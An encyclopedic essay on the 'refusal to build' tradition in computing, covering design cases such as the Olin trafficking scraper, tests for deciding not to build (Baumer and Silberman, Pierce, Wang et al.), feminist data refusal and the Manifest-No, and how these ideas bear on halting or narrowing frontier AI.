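# Refusing to build: the "when not to design" tradition in computing and the case for halting or narrowing frontier AI

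## What it means to refuse to build a technology

In computing research, refusal means a deliberate decision by people or organisations not to build, use, supply data to or take part in a technology. Since the mid-2000s, some researchers in the related fields of human-computer interaction (HCI) and critical data studies have held that refusal can be the right result of design work, and that designers can reason towards it, write it up and teach it. HCI is the part of computer science that studies how people use computers and how to design systems that suit them. Critical data studies is a looser group of sociologists, media scholars, geographers and lawyers who study who collects data about whom, on what terms and who benefits. Some designers who share the outlook of critical data studies call their approach "critical computing", which Abebe et al. (2022) describe as work that questions the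 assumptions behind systems and behind the methods for developing them.

### Two refusals at Olin College

In autumn 2019, two student teams at Olin College of Engineering, a college of about 350 students outside Boston, declined to build systems that outside partners had requested. The better documented team belonged to PInT, a public interest technology clinic founded that year. *Care and Liberation in Creating a Student-Led Public Interest Technology Clinic* (Chowdhary, Daitzman et al., 2021) recounts the clinic's founding. The team's partner, a nonprofit working against human trafficking, wanted a web scraper that would copy advertisements from escort sites whenever the posters might be trafficking victims. The nonprofit's staff had done this by hand for more than a year with some success, according to Olin College's *The Art of Saying “No”* (2021), and hoped that automation would let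 them find more victims.

The students had already started work when their adviser, Erhardt Graeff, raised doubts. Some people who advertise on those sites do sex work by choice, and the scraper would take their photographs and personal details without their consent. In a podcast episode from Olin College (2022), Graeff said that the nonprofit handed data to the police by default, with no safeguards on what the police then did. An outside expert told the students that the nonprofit included no trafficking survivors and had no ties to survivors' groups. *Why STEM Students Need to Learn Design Refusal*, an essay from the American Association of Colleges and Universities, reports that the students also learned that two American laws against online sex trafficking had made voluntary sex work more dangerous by making it harder for sex workers to vet their clients. The essay adds that the team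 would have had no say over whom the nonprofit targeted or with whom it shared the data, and that the nonprofit had no plan for supporting victims after getting them out.

Several discussions about making the tool less harmful did not settle the matter, and the students refused to build it. They wrote their partner a long letter explaining why and gave a presentation to the college titled "Design No Harm".

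The rule behind their decision is less clear, because Graeff and Shreya Chowdhary, one of the students, describe it differently. Graeff says engineers should refuse when the likely harm is much greater than the likely benefit, or when the two cancel out. Chowdhary's version is stricter. She says the team had committed itself to doing no harm and would not accept even "minimal" harm. A more careful partner or firmer safeguards could have changed the decision under Graeff's rule, but hardly anything could have under Chowdhary's, since almost any tool for finding trafficking victims will expose somebody.

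The AAC&U essay compares the case with the work of Mike Baiocchi, a Stanford epidemiologist who does data work for the Brazilian government against trafficking and sexual abuse. The data he helps gather identify multinational companies with corrupt supply chains, whereas the Olin scraper would have identified individuals. The government also runs programmes to prevent trafficking and support victims. Baiocchi still calls it "a tough calculation". The Olin refusal is therefore evidence against one partner's use of one tool, and only weak evidence about data work on trafficking in general.

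The other Olin team, in a second programme that Graeff advised, also turned down its partner because of the harm the system might cause. *The Responsibility to Not Design and the Need for Citizen Professionalism* (Graeff, 2020) argues from the two cases that refusal needs to be taught and celebrated. However, the evidence comes from the side that refused. Neither the college's account nor Graeff's interview reports what the nonprofit did afterwards, so a reader cannot tell whether the refusal protected anyone or whether another programmer later wrote the scraper.

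### Why research was supposed to end in a design

Chowdhary said afterwards that nobody had ever told her that "no" was a valid conclusion. HCI researchers had met a similar expectation from their own reviewers. Dourish's *Implications for Design*, a 2006 paper for the field's CHI conference, examined how HCI treated ethnography, the anthropologist's method of observing a group's daily life from the inside over a long period. Ethnographic papers in HCI typically closed with a section headed "Implications for Design", and Dourish's informal evidence suggested that reviewers marked down papers without one. They would grant that the study was interesting but complain that they could not see what it meant for design.

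He traced the habit to the way ethnography came into the field. Laboratory tests worked well for some questions about software but badly for others, especially those about technology in everyday settings. HCI researchers took up fieldwork to answer those questions. They treated it as a technique for collecting facts and used it at the stage of a software project when developers gather requirements, or what the system must do. A study that yielded no requirements therefore looked like a failure. Funding reinforced this view, since engineers commanded much larger grants than social scientists and their demands tended to win.

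The expectation that ethnographic studies will end in design recommendations assumes that somebody will build something. Dourish objected to it mostly on scholarly grounds. He thought that reviewers were throwing away the analysis, which is the valuable part of ethnography, and keeping the list of features. He pointed to a study of the internet in Trinidad by Daniel Miller and Don Slater. The study's strength lay in showing how people used the internet to go on being Trinidadian while many of their relatives emigrated, not in product recommendations. He remarked only in passing that the most effective outcome of a study might be advice on what not to build, and he said plainly that he had nothing against design recommendations as such. His paper offers little support for refusal, but it weakened the main reason for thinking that advice not to build could not count as a finding. Later writers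 called such a finding an implication not to design, and Eric Baumer and Six Silberman proposed questions for reaching one.

A second line of work started from the people designers design for. *Beyond The User* (Satchell and Dourish, 2009) argued that HCI had always taken some interest in people who do not use a system, but generally regarded them as people who do not use it yet. The paper set out six forms of non-use, and only lagging adoption fits that description. Active resistance is a considered effort to keep a technology out of one's life. Disenchantment is grudging or partial use, often with nostalgia for whatever the technology replaced. Disenfranchisement is exclusion through poverty, geography or disability. Displacement occurs when, for example, villagers get their telephone messages through the one neighbour who owns a phone. Disinterest is not caring about a technology that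 fascinates researchers.

Most forms of non-use are not refusal. Someone who cannot afford a system has not made a decision about it, and a low number of users is not evidence of resistance until somebody has asked the non-users why they don't use it. Where people do resist, their reasons may have little to do with the machine. Satchell and Dourish follow the historian E. P. Thompson on the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machine looms in the nineteenth century. On this reading, the Luddites were fighting the end of established price arrangements and the arrival of industrial capitalism, and had no general objection to new technology. The looms were both a means and a symbol of that change.

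Developers have a motive to ignore such reasons. Satchell and Dourish cite Philip Agre's analysis of a paper about a system for tracking people around a workplace, whose developers treated privacy worries chiefly as a threat to their project. Satchell and Dourish wanted designers to take non-users seriously on their own terms, but did not go as far as recommending that nothing be made. In one study of digital screens for city neighbourhoods, the researchers found the residents who opposed the screens the most compelling group, but still designed a screen, showing a quiet cityscape that objectors could more easily ignore. Satchell and Dourish offer these cases as illustrations and claim no systematic evidence. Baumer, Burrell and colleagues later added, in *On the Importance and Implications of Studying Technology Non-Use* (2015), that use and non-use are not opposites but different arrangements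 of the same social and technical practices.

Still, if people can have good reasons not to use a technology, a designer who learns those reasons early enough has grounds for refusing to build it. Feminist and Indigenous scholars came to refusal differently, starting from power over bodies, land and knowledge.

### Five acts that share a name

"Refusal" now covers very different kinds of conduct. MIT's *Q&A* on refusal as an act of design presents a framework with four facets (autonomy, time, power and cost) to help people recognise these actions as instances of one idea. Its example is a facial recognition dataset that IBM made from people's photographs without their consent. IBM let individuals withdraw their pictures, a group brought a class action, and around the same time many American cities passed local bans. Judging whether a refusal will work also requires knowing how these actions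 differ. Withdrawing a photograph restricts only what IBM does with that photograph, while a city's law binds even people who never agreed to it.

Engineers, designers and researchers can decline to design a system before it exists, but they need to be able to turn down the work and still get by. The Olin students risked a bad start for their clinic and a partner's goodwill, but not a salary. According to the AAC&U essay, teachers fear that their graduates will lose jobs for trying the same thing. Refusing is easier for people who act as a group or have skills that are hard to replace. Executives at Axon, which makes the Taser, created an AI ethics board when they realised they could not hire the best engineers without one.

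Any person or organisation with an alternative can choose not to use a technology. Parolees whom the authorities track by GPS, another of Satchell and Dourish's cases, have no alternative. A shopkeeper can manage without an email address, though he may feel obliged to apologise for it. Even people who succeed in avoiding a technology still live among its users, so non-use protects them poorly against effects that reach them anyway.

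Individuals and communities can also withhold data, but only if they know that someone is collecting it and have some power over the collector, such as a legal right or a researcher's need for their cooperation. The people in the escort advertisements had neither the knowledge nor the power, and the students in effect refused for them. The community groups that Chelsea Barabas approached as a doctoral student at MIT were in a stronger position. She brought them ideas for further research on COMPAS, a risk score that courts in several American states use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. They told her that they did not want more work on removing bias from algorithms and urged her to study judges instead. She changed her line of research, and she calls this kind of refusal "generative" because it opened a different inquiry.

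Abandonment is an organisation's decision to stop building or using a system. Employees and outsiders can press it to stop, as Google's staff did when they protested successfully against a Pentagon contract in 2018, but whoever controls the system or the contract makes the decision. By the time it stops, the organisation has usually spent money on the technology and arranged work around it. It may also have a record of what the technology did, which a team considering a proposal does not have.

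A moratorium suspends a whole class of systems, either for a fixed time or until developers meet stated conditions. Legislatures and regulators can impose one. Competing companies could also agree to one, though any of them might later leave. For a moratorium to hold, someone must have the power to bind those who disagree, which requires detecting violations and stopping them. A city council has that power only within its own jurisdiction.

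AI developers use "refusal" in an unrelated sense, for a chatbot declining a user's prompt. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) measured refusals of that kind and noted that critical scholars mean something else by the term. Declining a prompt is a feature of an existing product, not refusal in the sense that concerns Graeff or Barabas.

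### Frontier AI, and what refusing it would mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the training runs that produce them. A training run is the long computation, on very large numbers of specialised chips, in which a model learns from data. In late 2026 only a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train models at this level, and the leader can change within months. GPT-5 was OpenAI's newest main model when Dai and colleagues tested it in 2025; a year later the company had released several successors. Their study tested models on 421 social topics, from gun policy to religion, and people use the same general-purpose models to write software and summarise documents.

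Halting means stopping the training of more capable general-purpose models, either for a time or until developers meet certain conditions. Narrowing means building AI only for bounded tasks whose use and failures people can specify and test. A company that halts by itself is choosing not to design, but a government that halts everyone is imposing a moratorium, which requires a different level of power. Narrowing is closer to the Olin students' first attempt to find a less dangerous version of the scraper, or to Baiocchi's choice to help gather data on companies but not on individual victims.

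This tradition formed around single systems and identifiable communities, so it is unclear whether it supports halting or narrowing frontier AI. The students worried that they could not control what one nonprofit did with one tool. That worry seems to apply with more force to a company that releases a general-purpose model, because the company knows far less about what its customers will do. Other parts of the students' reasoning depended on the small scale. They could question the one organisation that wanted the scraper and say who was likely to suffer from it. Nobody can do the same for a model with users in most countries, many of whom are glad to have it.

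Dourish saw a version of this difficulty in 2006, when he wrote about participatory design, a movement with Scandinavian roots in which designers work with the people who will use a system. He thought it was good at bringing particular people together over a particular matter but had more trouble connecting those local meetings to anything global.

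## Tests for deciding that a technology should not be built

In *Undesigning Technology* (2012), Pierce argued to HCI researchers that readers have little reason to trust a team's advice on what to build if the team never considers whether its fieldwork counts against a technology. This is the best case for treating "do not build" as a design finding, and it does not depend on hostility to computers. A study that shows where a system would be useless or harmful helps other designers see the system's limits before they spend any money.

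Designers also need to consider early on whether to build the technology at all. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) criticises researchers who try to make machine learning fair by starting with a model and then taking account of more and more of its surroundings, such as the judge who reads a risk score and may ignore it. Each step can improve the model, but because these researchers start from the technology, they never get a chance to ask whether anyone should build it.

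### Three questions for designers

In their short 2011 paper *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)*, Baumer and Silberman proposed three questions to ask about any system.

The first test is whether a low-tech or no-tech approach would work equally well. At a conference panel on food, someone suggested putting temperature sensors in a garden so the gardener could plant tomatoes in warm spots and greens in cool ones. Gardeners have managed this without sensors for hundreds of years. The sensors would need testing and maintenance, would eventually break, and might leave toxic waste behind. Baumer and Silberman suggested asking nearby gardeners instead, since they know the local soil and rainfall.

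Their second question is whether the technology might do more harm than the situation it addresses. Another research team had designed a handheld device for taking notes in church. Churchgoers already took notes and wanted to find them again later, but the people in the study hesitated to use the device because they thought operating a computer during the service might disturb the "inner stillness" of worship.

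The last question is whether the technology solves a version of the problem that suits a computer instead of the problem itself. A carbon calculator will show that a hybrid car emits less than a petrol car, but it leaves out the disposal of the hybrid's battery, which causes a different kind of damage that can't be converted into tonnes of carbon. It also does little to encourage users to consider a bicycle or a bus pass, or to help those whose towns have no buses.

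The church example is the most convincing because the evidence came from people who might have used the device. Baumer and Silberman don't report any gardener's opinion of the sensors, and a beginner without knowledgeable neighbours might have liked them. The answer depends heavily on who judges whether an alternative is "equally viable". Baumer and Silberman show that the carbon calculator is incomplete, which could be a reason to improve it or add a warning.

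Baumer and Silberman did not want their questions to rule out much. They wrote that their paper was not an argument against technology in general, and they told researchers to keep building, as both had done. They hoped the field would build fewer systems and choose the cases where computing is particularly apt. They also asked researchers to publish abandoned designs, with the reasons for abandoning them. In their view, a report that people hated a system is of little use unless it explains where, how and why the system failed.

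### Degrees of undesigning

Pierce tried to map the choices between building a system and rejecting it. He called the deliberate negation of technology "undesigning" and ordered its forms by how much they negate. Inhibition makes particular uses harder, as speed bumps do for fast driving. Displacement pushes a technology out of a routine, for instance when a household moves its television out of the living room. Erasure eliminates an existing technology. Pierce's example is Japan in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, where the samurai gave up guns and went back to swords. Foreclosure stops a technology before it has fully emerged.

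Erasure and foreclosure can also be local. A town can remove a nuclear power plant without abolishing nuclear power, and a café can exclude laptops by offering no Wi-Fi or sockets. Pierce used the term "safeguarding" to mean identifying people whom a technology would harm or would not help, then campaigning to keep it away from them.

These distinctions help because people who agree that a system is dangerous may still disagree about how far to limit it. When the Olin students looked for a less harmful version of their scraper, they were trying inhibition. Their eventual refusal foreclosed the tool only in their own work. But Pierce's scheme has no rule for choosing between degrees. He even suggested, as a provocation, that declining to design mobile phones could count as a form of design.

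### From the designer's judgement to a collective decision

Baumer, Silberman and Pierce wrote for designers and researchers, who can act on their own conclusions more easily than most employees can. Barocas, Biega and colleagues (2020), in *When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy*, pointed out that an engineer or student who finds a project unacceptable typically has no say, because someone more senior decides whether it goes ahead. Their paper is the abstract of a plenary session at a January 2020 conference in Barcelona on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. They tied the question of when not to build to the broader question of how societies should decide together which technologies they need and want.

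The speakers came from Facebook, Google, Accenture and OpenAI, and from universities and research institutes. Anyone in the audience could join the panel by taking an empty chair, and a panellist then had to leave. The organisers wanted to discuss two open questions about what happens after a moratorium: whether its supporters mean to reject a technology completely or to pause it until rules exist, and whether regulators can make a technology disappear at all.

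One case in the slides of Barocas and colleagues shows why the difference matters. De'Aira Bryant, a doctoral student at Georgia Tech, gave a talk called "When Not to Deploy (Yet)" about proposals to use facial and emotion recognition in American schools for security and for monitoring pupils. The "yet" means that someone has to set the conditions for deployment, and pupils do not normally choose their school's software.

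### Tasks that software cannot do

Selbst and colleagues defined the "solutionism trap" as the failure to see that the best solution to a problem may not involve technology. They described two situations in which even careful modelling will not work. In the first, people disagree about what fairness means or keep changing their minds, but programmers have to fix a definition, which stays in the code after people's views change. In the second, an adequate model would need more information than anyone could collect or compute, and approximations are as likely to make matters worse as better. Selbst and colleagues recommended studying the likely effects before introducing anything, especially where the stakes are as high as in criminal justice.

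The point about contested definitions may rule out too much, since judges and officials also have to apply disputed ideas. But a judge can hear an argument about the definition during the case, whereas a risk score doesn't change in response to a defendant's argument about what it should measure.

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) started with a simpler question, whether the system works. A system that does not work has no benefits to weigh against its harms. Michigan's software for detecting unemployment fraud falsely flagged more than 20,000 claims. New York's transport authority reportedly continued its facial recognition programme after a trial with a 100% error rate. Raji and colleagues complained that critics of AI, like the companies selling it, often assume that the products work as advertised.

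"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" sorts 283 failures from 2012 to 2021 into four groups: impossible tasks, engineering mistakes, failures that appear after deployment, and false or misleading claims about what a product can do. Only an impossible task is a reason never to build the system, because developers can in principle fix the other faults. Some tasks are impossible in concept. Researchers at Harrisburg University claimed in 2020 that they could infer criminality from faces, but a face carries no information about crime except through the prejudices of those who decide who counts as a criminal. Others are impossible in practice. Software that predicts crime would need accurate records of when and where crimes happen, and police records reflect which victims report crimes and where officers patrol.

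Raji and colleagues drew their cases from a database of incidents and controversies, so the numbers do not measure how often AI fails overall. They conceded that arguments that a task is impossible sometimes rest on philosophical or morally contested grounds and may need support from evidence of more ordinary failures. A finding that a technology doesn't work can also go out of date, unless the obstacle lies in the task itself.

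### Predictions about individuals

The most detailed test, in *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), applies to a single class of software. The paper defines predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual, then using the prediction to make a decision about that individual. This excludes a program that forecasts which streets need police patrols, because it concerns places, and one that imitates past decisions by college admissions officers, because it makes no forecast.

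The researchers reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and examined eight that had serious consequences for people. In each case the developer had to replace what the user wanted to know with something measurable.

| System | What the user wants to know | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Risk of releasing a defendant before trial | Re-arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court |
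| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Placement in foster care, or repeated referrals, within two years |
| HireVue | Job performance | Success after joining a firm, by some measure |
| EAB Navigate | Whether a student will drop out | Varies, for example enrolment the next autumn |
| Upstart | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary |
| Facebook suicide prediction | Suicide risk | Whether an assessor judged the person to be at high risk |
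| Optum ImpactPro | Medical need | Healthcare costs |
| Velogica | Life insurance risk | Death, or a lapsed policy |

Wang and colleagues listed seven flaws that they thought better engineering could not easily remove:

- A correct prediction may not lead to a good decision. A college may rightly predict that a student will leave, but extra tuition will not keep someone who is moving to another city.
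- The measurable target differs from the real concern. Healthcare costs are a poor guide to need when some patients have trouble getting care.
- The training data describe different people or places. One pretrial tool used 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions, but in some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data, so courts there detain too many people.
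- Nobody can predict some social outcomes well. A simple model with two facts about each defendant did nearly as well as COMPAS, which had 137.
- Error rates differ between groups, and no adjustment can equalise every kind of error at once.
- Proper appeals take time and staff, which reduces the promised savings. A Dutch system wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, and those whom it accused on incorrect data had no recourse. The cabinet resigned over it.
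- People respond to the score. Under one proposed rule for allocating kidneys, patients would have had a reason to neglect their health, because those whose kidneys failed younger had a better chance of a transplant.

Wang and colleagues found firm or partial evidence of every flaw in all eight systems. This shows that the problems recur, but it is weaker evidence that they are unavoidable, because the researchers compiled the flaws from past controversies and counted partial evidence. The evidence was often partial because developers disclosed so little. The survey also does not measure whether human decision-makers would have done better.

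Wang and colleagues want to shift the burden of proof from campaigners, who have usually had to show that a system is harmful, to developers, and would stop developers who can't show that their system is harmless. The 2023 draft calls such systems "presumptively illegitimate". The abstract of the journal version, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), replaces this phrase with the claim that they fail "on their own terms", meaning that they do not deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that their developers promise. The revised wording is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on a theory of what makes a decision legitimate.

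### Harm that does not depend on failure

All the flaws on that list concern a gap between what a system is claimed to do and what it does. In *Facial Recognition is the Plutonium of AI*, Stark (2019) argued that facial recognition would be harmful even if it worked perfectly. The software turns features of a face into numbers and compares them. In Stark's view, sorting human bodies by number has always been a way of creating racial categories and making them seem natural, so facial recognition would push even a society without racism towards becoming racist. He concluded that governments should ban the technology for almost all practical purposes, much as they restrict plutonium.

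Stark's claim that the harm is intrinsic is the weakest part of his case. A phone that checks its owner's face against one stored picture need not assign the owner to a race, and he does not show that the comparison alone produces a racial ranking. He also allows a possible exception, under strict regulation, for devices that help people with impaired vision. That implies some weighing of harms against benefits, and his argument is stronger in that form. Stark cites Woodrow Hartzog and Evan Selinger, who noted that people can't easily hide or change their faces, that cameras are cheap, and that governments already hold databases matching faces to names. He also borrows Sebastian Benthall's rule that nobody should build a machine-learning system for a decision if a better method without machine learning already exists. He thinks most uses of facial recognition to confirm someone's identity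 fail that test because other methods work just as well. The Ploughshares Monitor's *The “plutonium of AI”* (2019) reports the opposing view that police have legitimate uses for facial recognition, such as finding a missing child, and that regulation would be enough.

### A tool for predicting child neglect

Suppose a county wants software, modeled on the Allegheny tool, to help it decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. Some of the tests give an answer before anyone writes code, while others depend on evidence that the two sides will dispute.

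Baumer and Silberman's question of whether a technology solves a substitute problem is easy to answer for the Allegheny model. Its specification shows that it predicts foster placements and repeated referrals, which record what agencies and callers do. A neglected child whom nobody reports looks safe in such data, and a family with a hostile neighbour may look dangerous. The county might still reply that its staff also rely on imperfect signs and that this one is good enough.

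The answer is less certain on functionality. Family records have some plausible connection with neglect, so the task is not absurd in the way that reading criminality from faces is. But no county has a complete record of neglect, just as no police force has a complete record of crime. Wang and colleagues add that Allegheny's data cover people who use public services and leave out better-off families with private insurance. Officials who accept Raji and colleagues' reasoning about predictive policing could decide against the tool without a trial. Others would want a trial, but they would probably have to judge the results by the same incomplete records.

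The solutionism trap also seems to apply, because people disagree about where poverty ends and neglect begins. That disagreement is a reason not to build a fixed definition into software, but the county still has to decide which families to visit.

Evidence has to settle whether a simpler method would do as well. Wang and colleagues note that formulas people can work out by hand are about as accurate as machine learning on a range of tasks. The county might therefore reject the software only to adopt a one-page checklist that predicts the same flawed target. It could instead rely on the staff's judgement alone, but human judgement is inconsistent and often biased, which is one reason agencies want such tools.

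Weighing harms is harder still, because the county must compare children it fails to protect with families it investigates needlessly. The errors will also fall unevenly. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 families, and 200 families in the first and 100 in the second will have a child taken into care. Suppose also that the tool catches half of these families in each group, and that half of its warnings in each group are correct. It will then wrongly flag 100 of the other 800 families in the first group, or 12.5%, and 50 of the other 900 in the second, or about 5.6%. A family in the first group that would never have lost a child is therefore more than twice as likely to face a needless investigation, even though the warnings are equally reliable for both groups. Unless the tool predicts perfectly, the developer cannot equalize the share of at-risk families caught, the share of warnings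 that are correct, and the share of other families wrongly flagged while the groups' underlying rates differ, and deciding which of these to leave unequal is a political choice.

If the developer bears the burden of proof, the county should not proceed until it has answered the seven criticisms. Defenders of the tool can fairly object that the existing system also harms children, so caution does not obviously favour keeping that system as it is. The best reason to put the burden on the developer anyway is that the agency and its supplier have data that the families lack. Oregon withdrew a similar tool after critics published evidence of racial bias in Allegheny's tool, but families in another county might not have researchers looking into their case.

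An argument like Stark's would rule out the tool however accurate it was. But the argument would work only if the county accepted that giving parents a risk score is harmful in itself, and no trial could persuade officials who thought otherwise.

Pierce's degrees would let the county limit the tool without rejecting it. The county could hide the score until a staff member had recorded an independent judgement, or use the tool only to offer help and not to decide whether to investigate. The concerns of the 2020 session apply to all these choices, since the parents the tool would score are unlikely to be present when the county makes them.

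### Whether the tests are too vague

A developer might object that none of this amounts to a test. Baumer and Silberman do not define "equally viable" or say how much harm is too much. Wang and colleagues admit that for most applications there is no agreement on acceptable accuracy or on how to weigh false alarms against missed cases. Two careful people could therefore answer every question about the neglect tool and still disagree about whether to build it.

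Selbst and colleagues accept that frameworks of this kind cannot provide definitive solutions, but think they can bring some order to a messy decision. In the neglect case, the tests separate a fact about the specification, a dispute about what neglect means, and a judgement about needless investigations, so people who disagree can at least find out which of these they disagree about. A numerical threshold would not necessarily be an improvement. According to a study of HireVue's models, a score above 0.60, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, suggests that a model separates good candidates from bad "fairly well". Wang and colleagues point out that the study gave no evidence for that standard.

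The reply is sound but incomplete, because anyone who wants to build and judges their own answers can easily pass vague questions. It would help if researchers published their abandoned alternatives, as Baumer and Silberman request, and if a rule required someone other than the developer to judge the case. The county would then have to say publicly how many needless investigations it would accept for each neglected child it found.

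## Feminist refusal of data practices

Designers and officials would apply most of the tests for deciding against a technology, and the parents in the child-neglect example could only hope that someone applied them well. Feminist scholars of data start from the people the data describe, and ask what those people can refuse and what they would want instead.

### The Feminist Data Manifest-No

In August 2019, Marika Cifor and Patricia Garcia held a Feminist Data Studies Workshop at the University of Michigan. After discussing one another's research, the participants together wrote the Feminist Data Manifest-No, a list of 32 articles on how companies, governments and researchers collect and use data. The website, *The Manifest-No* (Cifor, Garcia and colleagues), lists ten drafters from seven universities in the United States, Canada and Britain. *The Feminist Data Manifest-NO* (Sutherland, Cifor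 and colleagues, 2023) reprinted the text with essays by four of the drafters.

Each article pairs a refusal with a commitment. In the third, for example, the authors refuse the perpetual use of data about people and commit to laying data to rest when it no longer serves the people it describes.

The first article is a refusal to assume that risk and harm mean the same thing for everyone, and a commitment to acknowledge that past violence and exploitation leave some communities more exposed. *Designing for Participation and Power in Data Collection and Analysis* (Zong, 2024) gives the example of face scans at American airports. Only American citizens can opt out of the scans, and airlines usually fail to tell them they can. Anyone who opts out faces a private search and extra screening, which officers are known to apply in a discriminatory way, particularly to people who look Muslim or Middle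 Eastern. A single estimate of the harm would average over these differences. The article is sound as a demand to find out who bears a harm before adding harms up. It can't rule out all common rules, since an airport needs some procedure for everyone.

The ninth article of the Feminist Data Manifest-No rejects "coercive permissions" and blocked access, and calls for "no" to be a real option in every online interaction. T. L. Cowan, one of the drafters, compares a typical cookie notice to a school bully who lets you choose whether to hand over your lunch with or without its paper bag. The manifesto also concedes that not everyone can refuse safely, so it puts the burden on whoever runs the system. It does not discuss who would pay. A news site that lives on targeted advertising might reply that readers who decline tracking should at least buy a subscription.

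The thirteenth article is harder to follow. It refuses to let people with privilege decide for those without it, and commits to research in which people represent themselves. That would count against the nonprofit that wanted the Olin scraper, but also against the students, who did not ask the people in the escort advertisements before declining to build it. The students could answer that building the scraper would have exposed those people, while not building it left them as they were. This is a good answer for people who do sex work by choice, but a worse one for any trafficking victim the tool might have found.

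Ten academics can also be accused of speaking for others. Their best defence is the twelfth article, which commits them to the view that "the people most screwed over by data have the best understanding of data". People who have lived with a system often know things about it that its developers don't. But many of the people whose photographs IBM put into its facial recognition dataset didn't know they were in it, so being harmed by data doesn't guarantee understanding. The academics partly allow for this in the seventh article, where they commit to making systems intelligible to the people those systems affect.

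### Refusal that commits to an alternative

Generative refusal commits the refuser to an alternative, which a boycott need not do. *Building, Shifting, & Employing Power* (DeVrio, Eslami and Holstein, 2024) describes Facebook users who logged out for a week over misinformation advertising aimed at Black users. The boycotters did not have to agree on what should replace Facebook, and they could return when the week ended. Twitter users who left for Mastodon, a network without an algorithmic feed, had chosen a replacement. The force of a refusal does not determine whether it is generative, since a legislature can ban a technology without putting anything in its place.

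The commitments in the Manifest-No vary in how much they oblige anyone to do. The fifteenth article adopts Planned Parenthood's model of consent, which has to be freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific. A designer could check a sign-up page against those criteria, but nobody could do the same with the twenty-eighth article's commitment to "radical disruption for social transformation".

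Cowan and Jas Rault, another drafter, applied the approach to their own research. They had a large collection of material from trans, feminist and queer culture ready to put online. The collector, the photographer and their universities' ethics boards had all agreed. Cowan and Rault kept it offline because they did not have consent from everyone named or pictured, and could not identify or contact some of them. They instead set up the Digital Research Ethics Collaboratory, where they share accounts of how to do digital research with proper consent. This was a real alternative, but the public did not get to see the collection, and some of the people in it might have liked to be seen.

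The drafters credit the idea to Indigenous feminist scholars, along with Black, Latinx, queer and trans thinkers. Rault, citing Audra Simpson, Eve Tuck, K. Wayne Yang and others, describes Indigenous refusal as saying "no" to taking part on a colonial state's terms and "yes" to Indigenous control of information. Their eleventh article takes the phrase "ruse of consent" from Simpson, who uses it for the pretence that Indigenous peoples would have agreed to what settlers took from them. The twenty-second follows Tuck in rejecting research that gathers evidence of damage to a community, and favours research that serves its members' desires.

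The original idea gets much of its force from who is refusing. An Indigenous nation that turns away a researcher exercises authority it already claims over its people and land, whereas the users of a website share no government or territory. The Manifest-No supports Indigenous sovereignty over data but does not say what would give other people comparable authority.

### Housing activists and official data

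People can also refuse to argue in the terms set by official data. *From Data Activism to Activism in a Time of Data-Centrism* (Andrus, Ghoshal and Dasgupta, 2025) studies three campaigns on housing and public services that relied on data to different degrees. It uses "data-centrism" to mean treating data as the most reliable way to understand the world and a sufficient basis for acting on it.

The Social Justice Coalition in South Africa had residents of Khayelitsha, a township near Cape Town, collect data for an audit of the city's sanitation services. City officials treated the report as an attack and denied its findings, and they responded to a second audit in much the same way. For the third, the organisers tried to make the data too rigorous to dispute, and in the rush they set aside residents' explanations for the service failures, which the available numbers could not support. A later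 guide to such audits warned that no amount of data will satisfy officials who are determined to undermine the findings.

The Anti-Eviction Mapping Project in San Francisco took a middle course between refusing to collect data and relying on data alone. Its members mapped evictions by property speculators, decided that the maps missed people's experience of losing a home, and began recording oral histories. They also kept collecting eviction records and built a tool that lets tenants look up their landlord's past evictions.

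Stop the Sweeps, a group in Seattle, documents the city's clearing of homeless people's camps without using datasets. The city runs a public dashboard that counts offers of shelter and pounds of debris removed during these clearings. The group's members go to the camps, help people move, and publish what they see. They have reported that residents were offered beds they could not use, in large shared halls, and that city workers threw away a disabled person's mobility aid. Andrus and colleagues call this "generative epistemological refusal", meaning that the group rejects the city's account of the problem and builds its own from direct experience.

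However, they found no case in which Stop the Sweeps explicitly contested the dashboard, so the refusal is partly their interpretation. Their study also does not measure whether the group's reports reduced the clearances. The South African case is better evidence because the organisers kept trying to use data and recorded what went wrong. But it shows only that data fail to persuade hostile officials, and the San Francisco tool suggests that similar records can still help tenants.

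### Four facets of refusal from below

In *Data Refusal From Below* (2024), Zong and Matias offered a way to compare refusals by people who have no say in how a data system works. They drew on the Manifest-No and on Ruha Benjamin's informed refusal, the idea that people should be able to decline without penalty. They consider refusal a form of design because refusers plan a different arrangement of services and power. They also think the four facets in MIT's *Q&A* apply to every refusal. Zong's dissertation describes the cases.

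Autonomy concerns whose interests a refusal protects. Members of Salus Coop, a health data cooperative, donate their records for medical research under a common licence that researchers must follow. Individual consent can't protect a group in this way. For example, when someone uploads a photograph of several people, the website prompts only the uploader for consent.

Time concerns whether people act before or after the harm. IBM's offer to remove photographs from its dataset was hard to use because the company would not tell people whether they were included and required an exact copy of each picture. People in Illinois brought a class action asking for $5,000 per person. The suit might deter other companies, but it could begin only after IBM had published about a million photographs.

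Power is the extent to which a refusal changes what the data collector does. Californians have a legal right to remove their faces from the data companies use to train facial recognition. If many people from a heavily policed group do so, the software may become less accurate for that group, but if they stay in, they help improve a product the company may sell to immigration officers. The company keeps building it either way. First Nations representatives in Canada had more effect when they designed and ran their own national health survey, which now informs health policy for their communities.

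Refusals of data collection differ in what people give up and in whether they make refusing easier for others. Janet Vertesi, a sociologist, hid her pregnancy from companies by paying cash for everything, building her own phone and asking friends and family not to mention her children online, and she lost contact with some relatives. Volunteers who run relays for Tor, a system for using the internet anonymously, make refusing easier for others because each relay makes everybody's traffic harder to trace.

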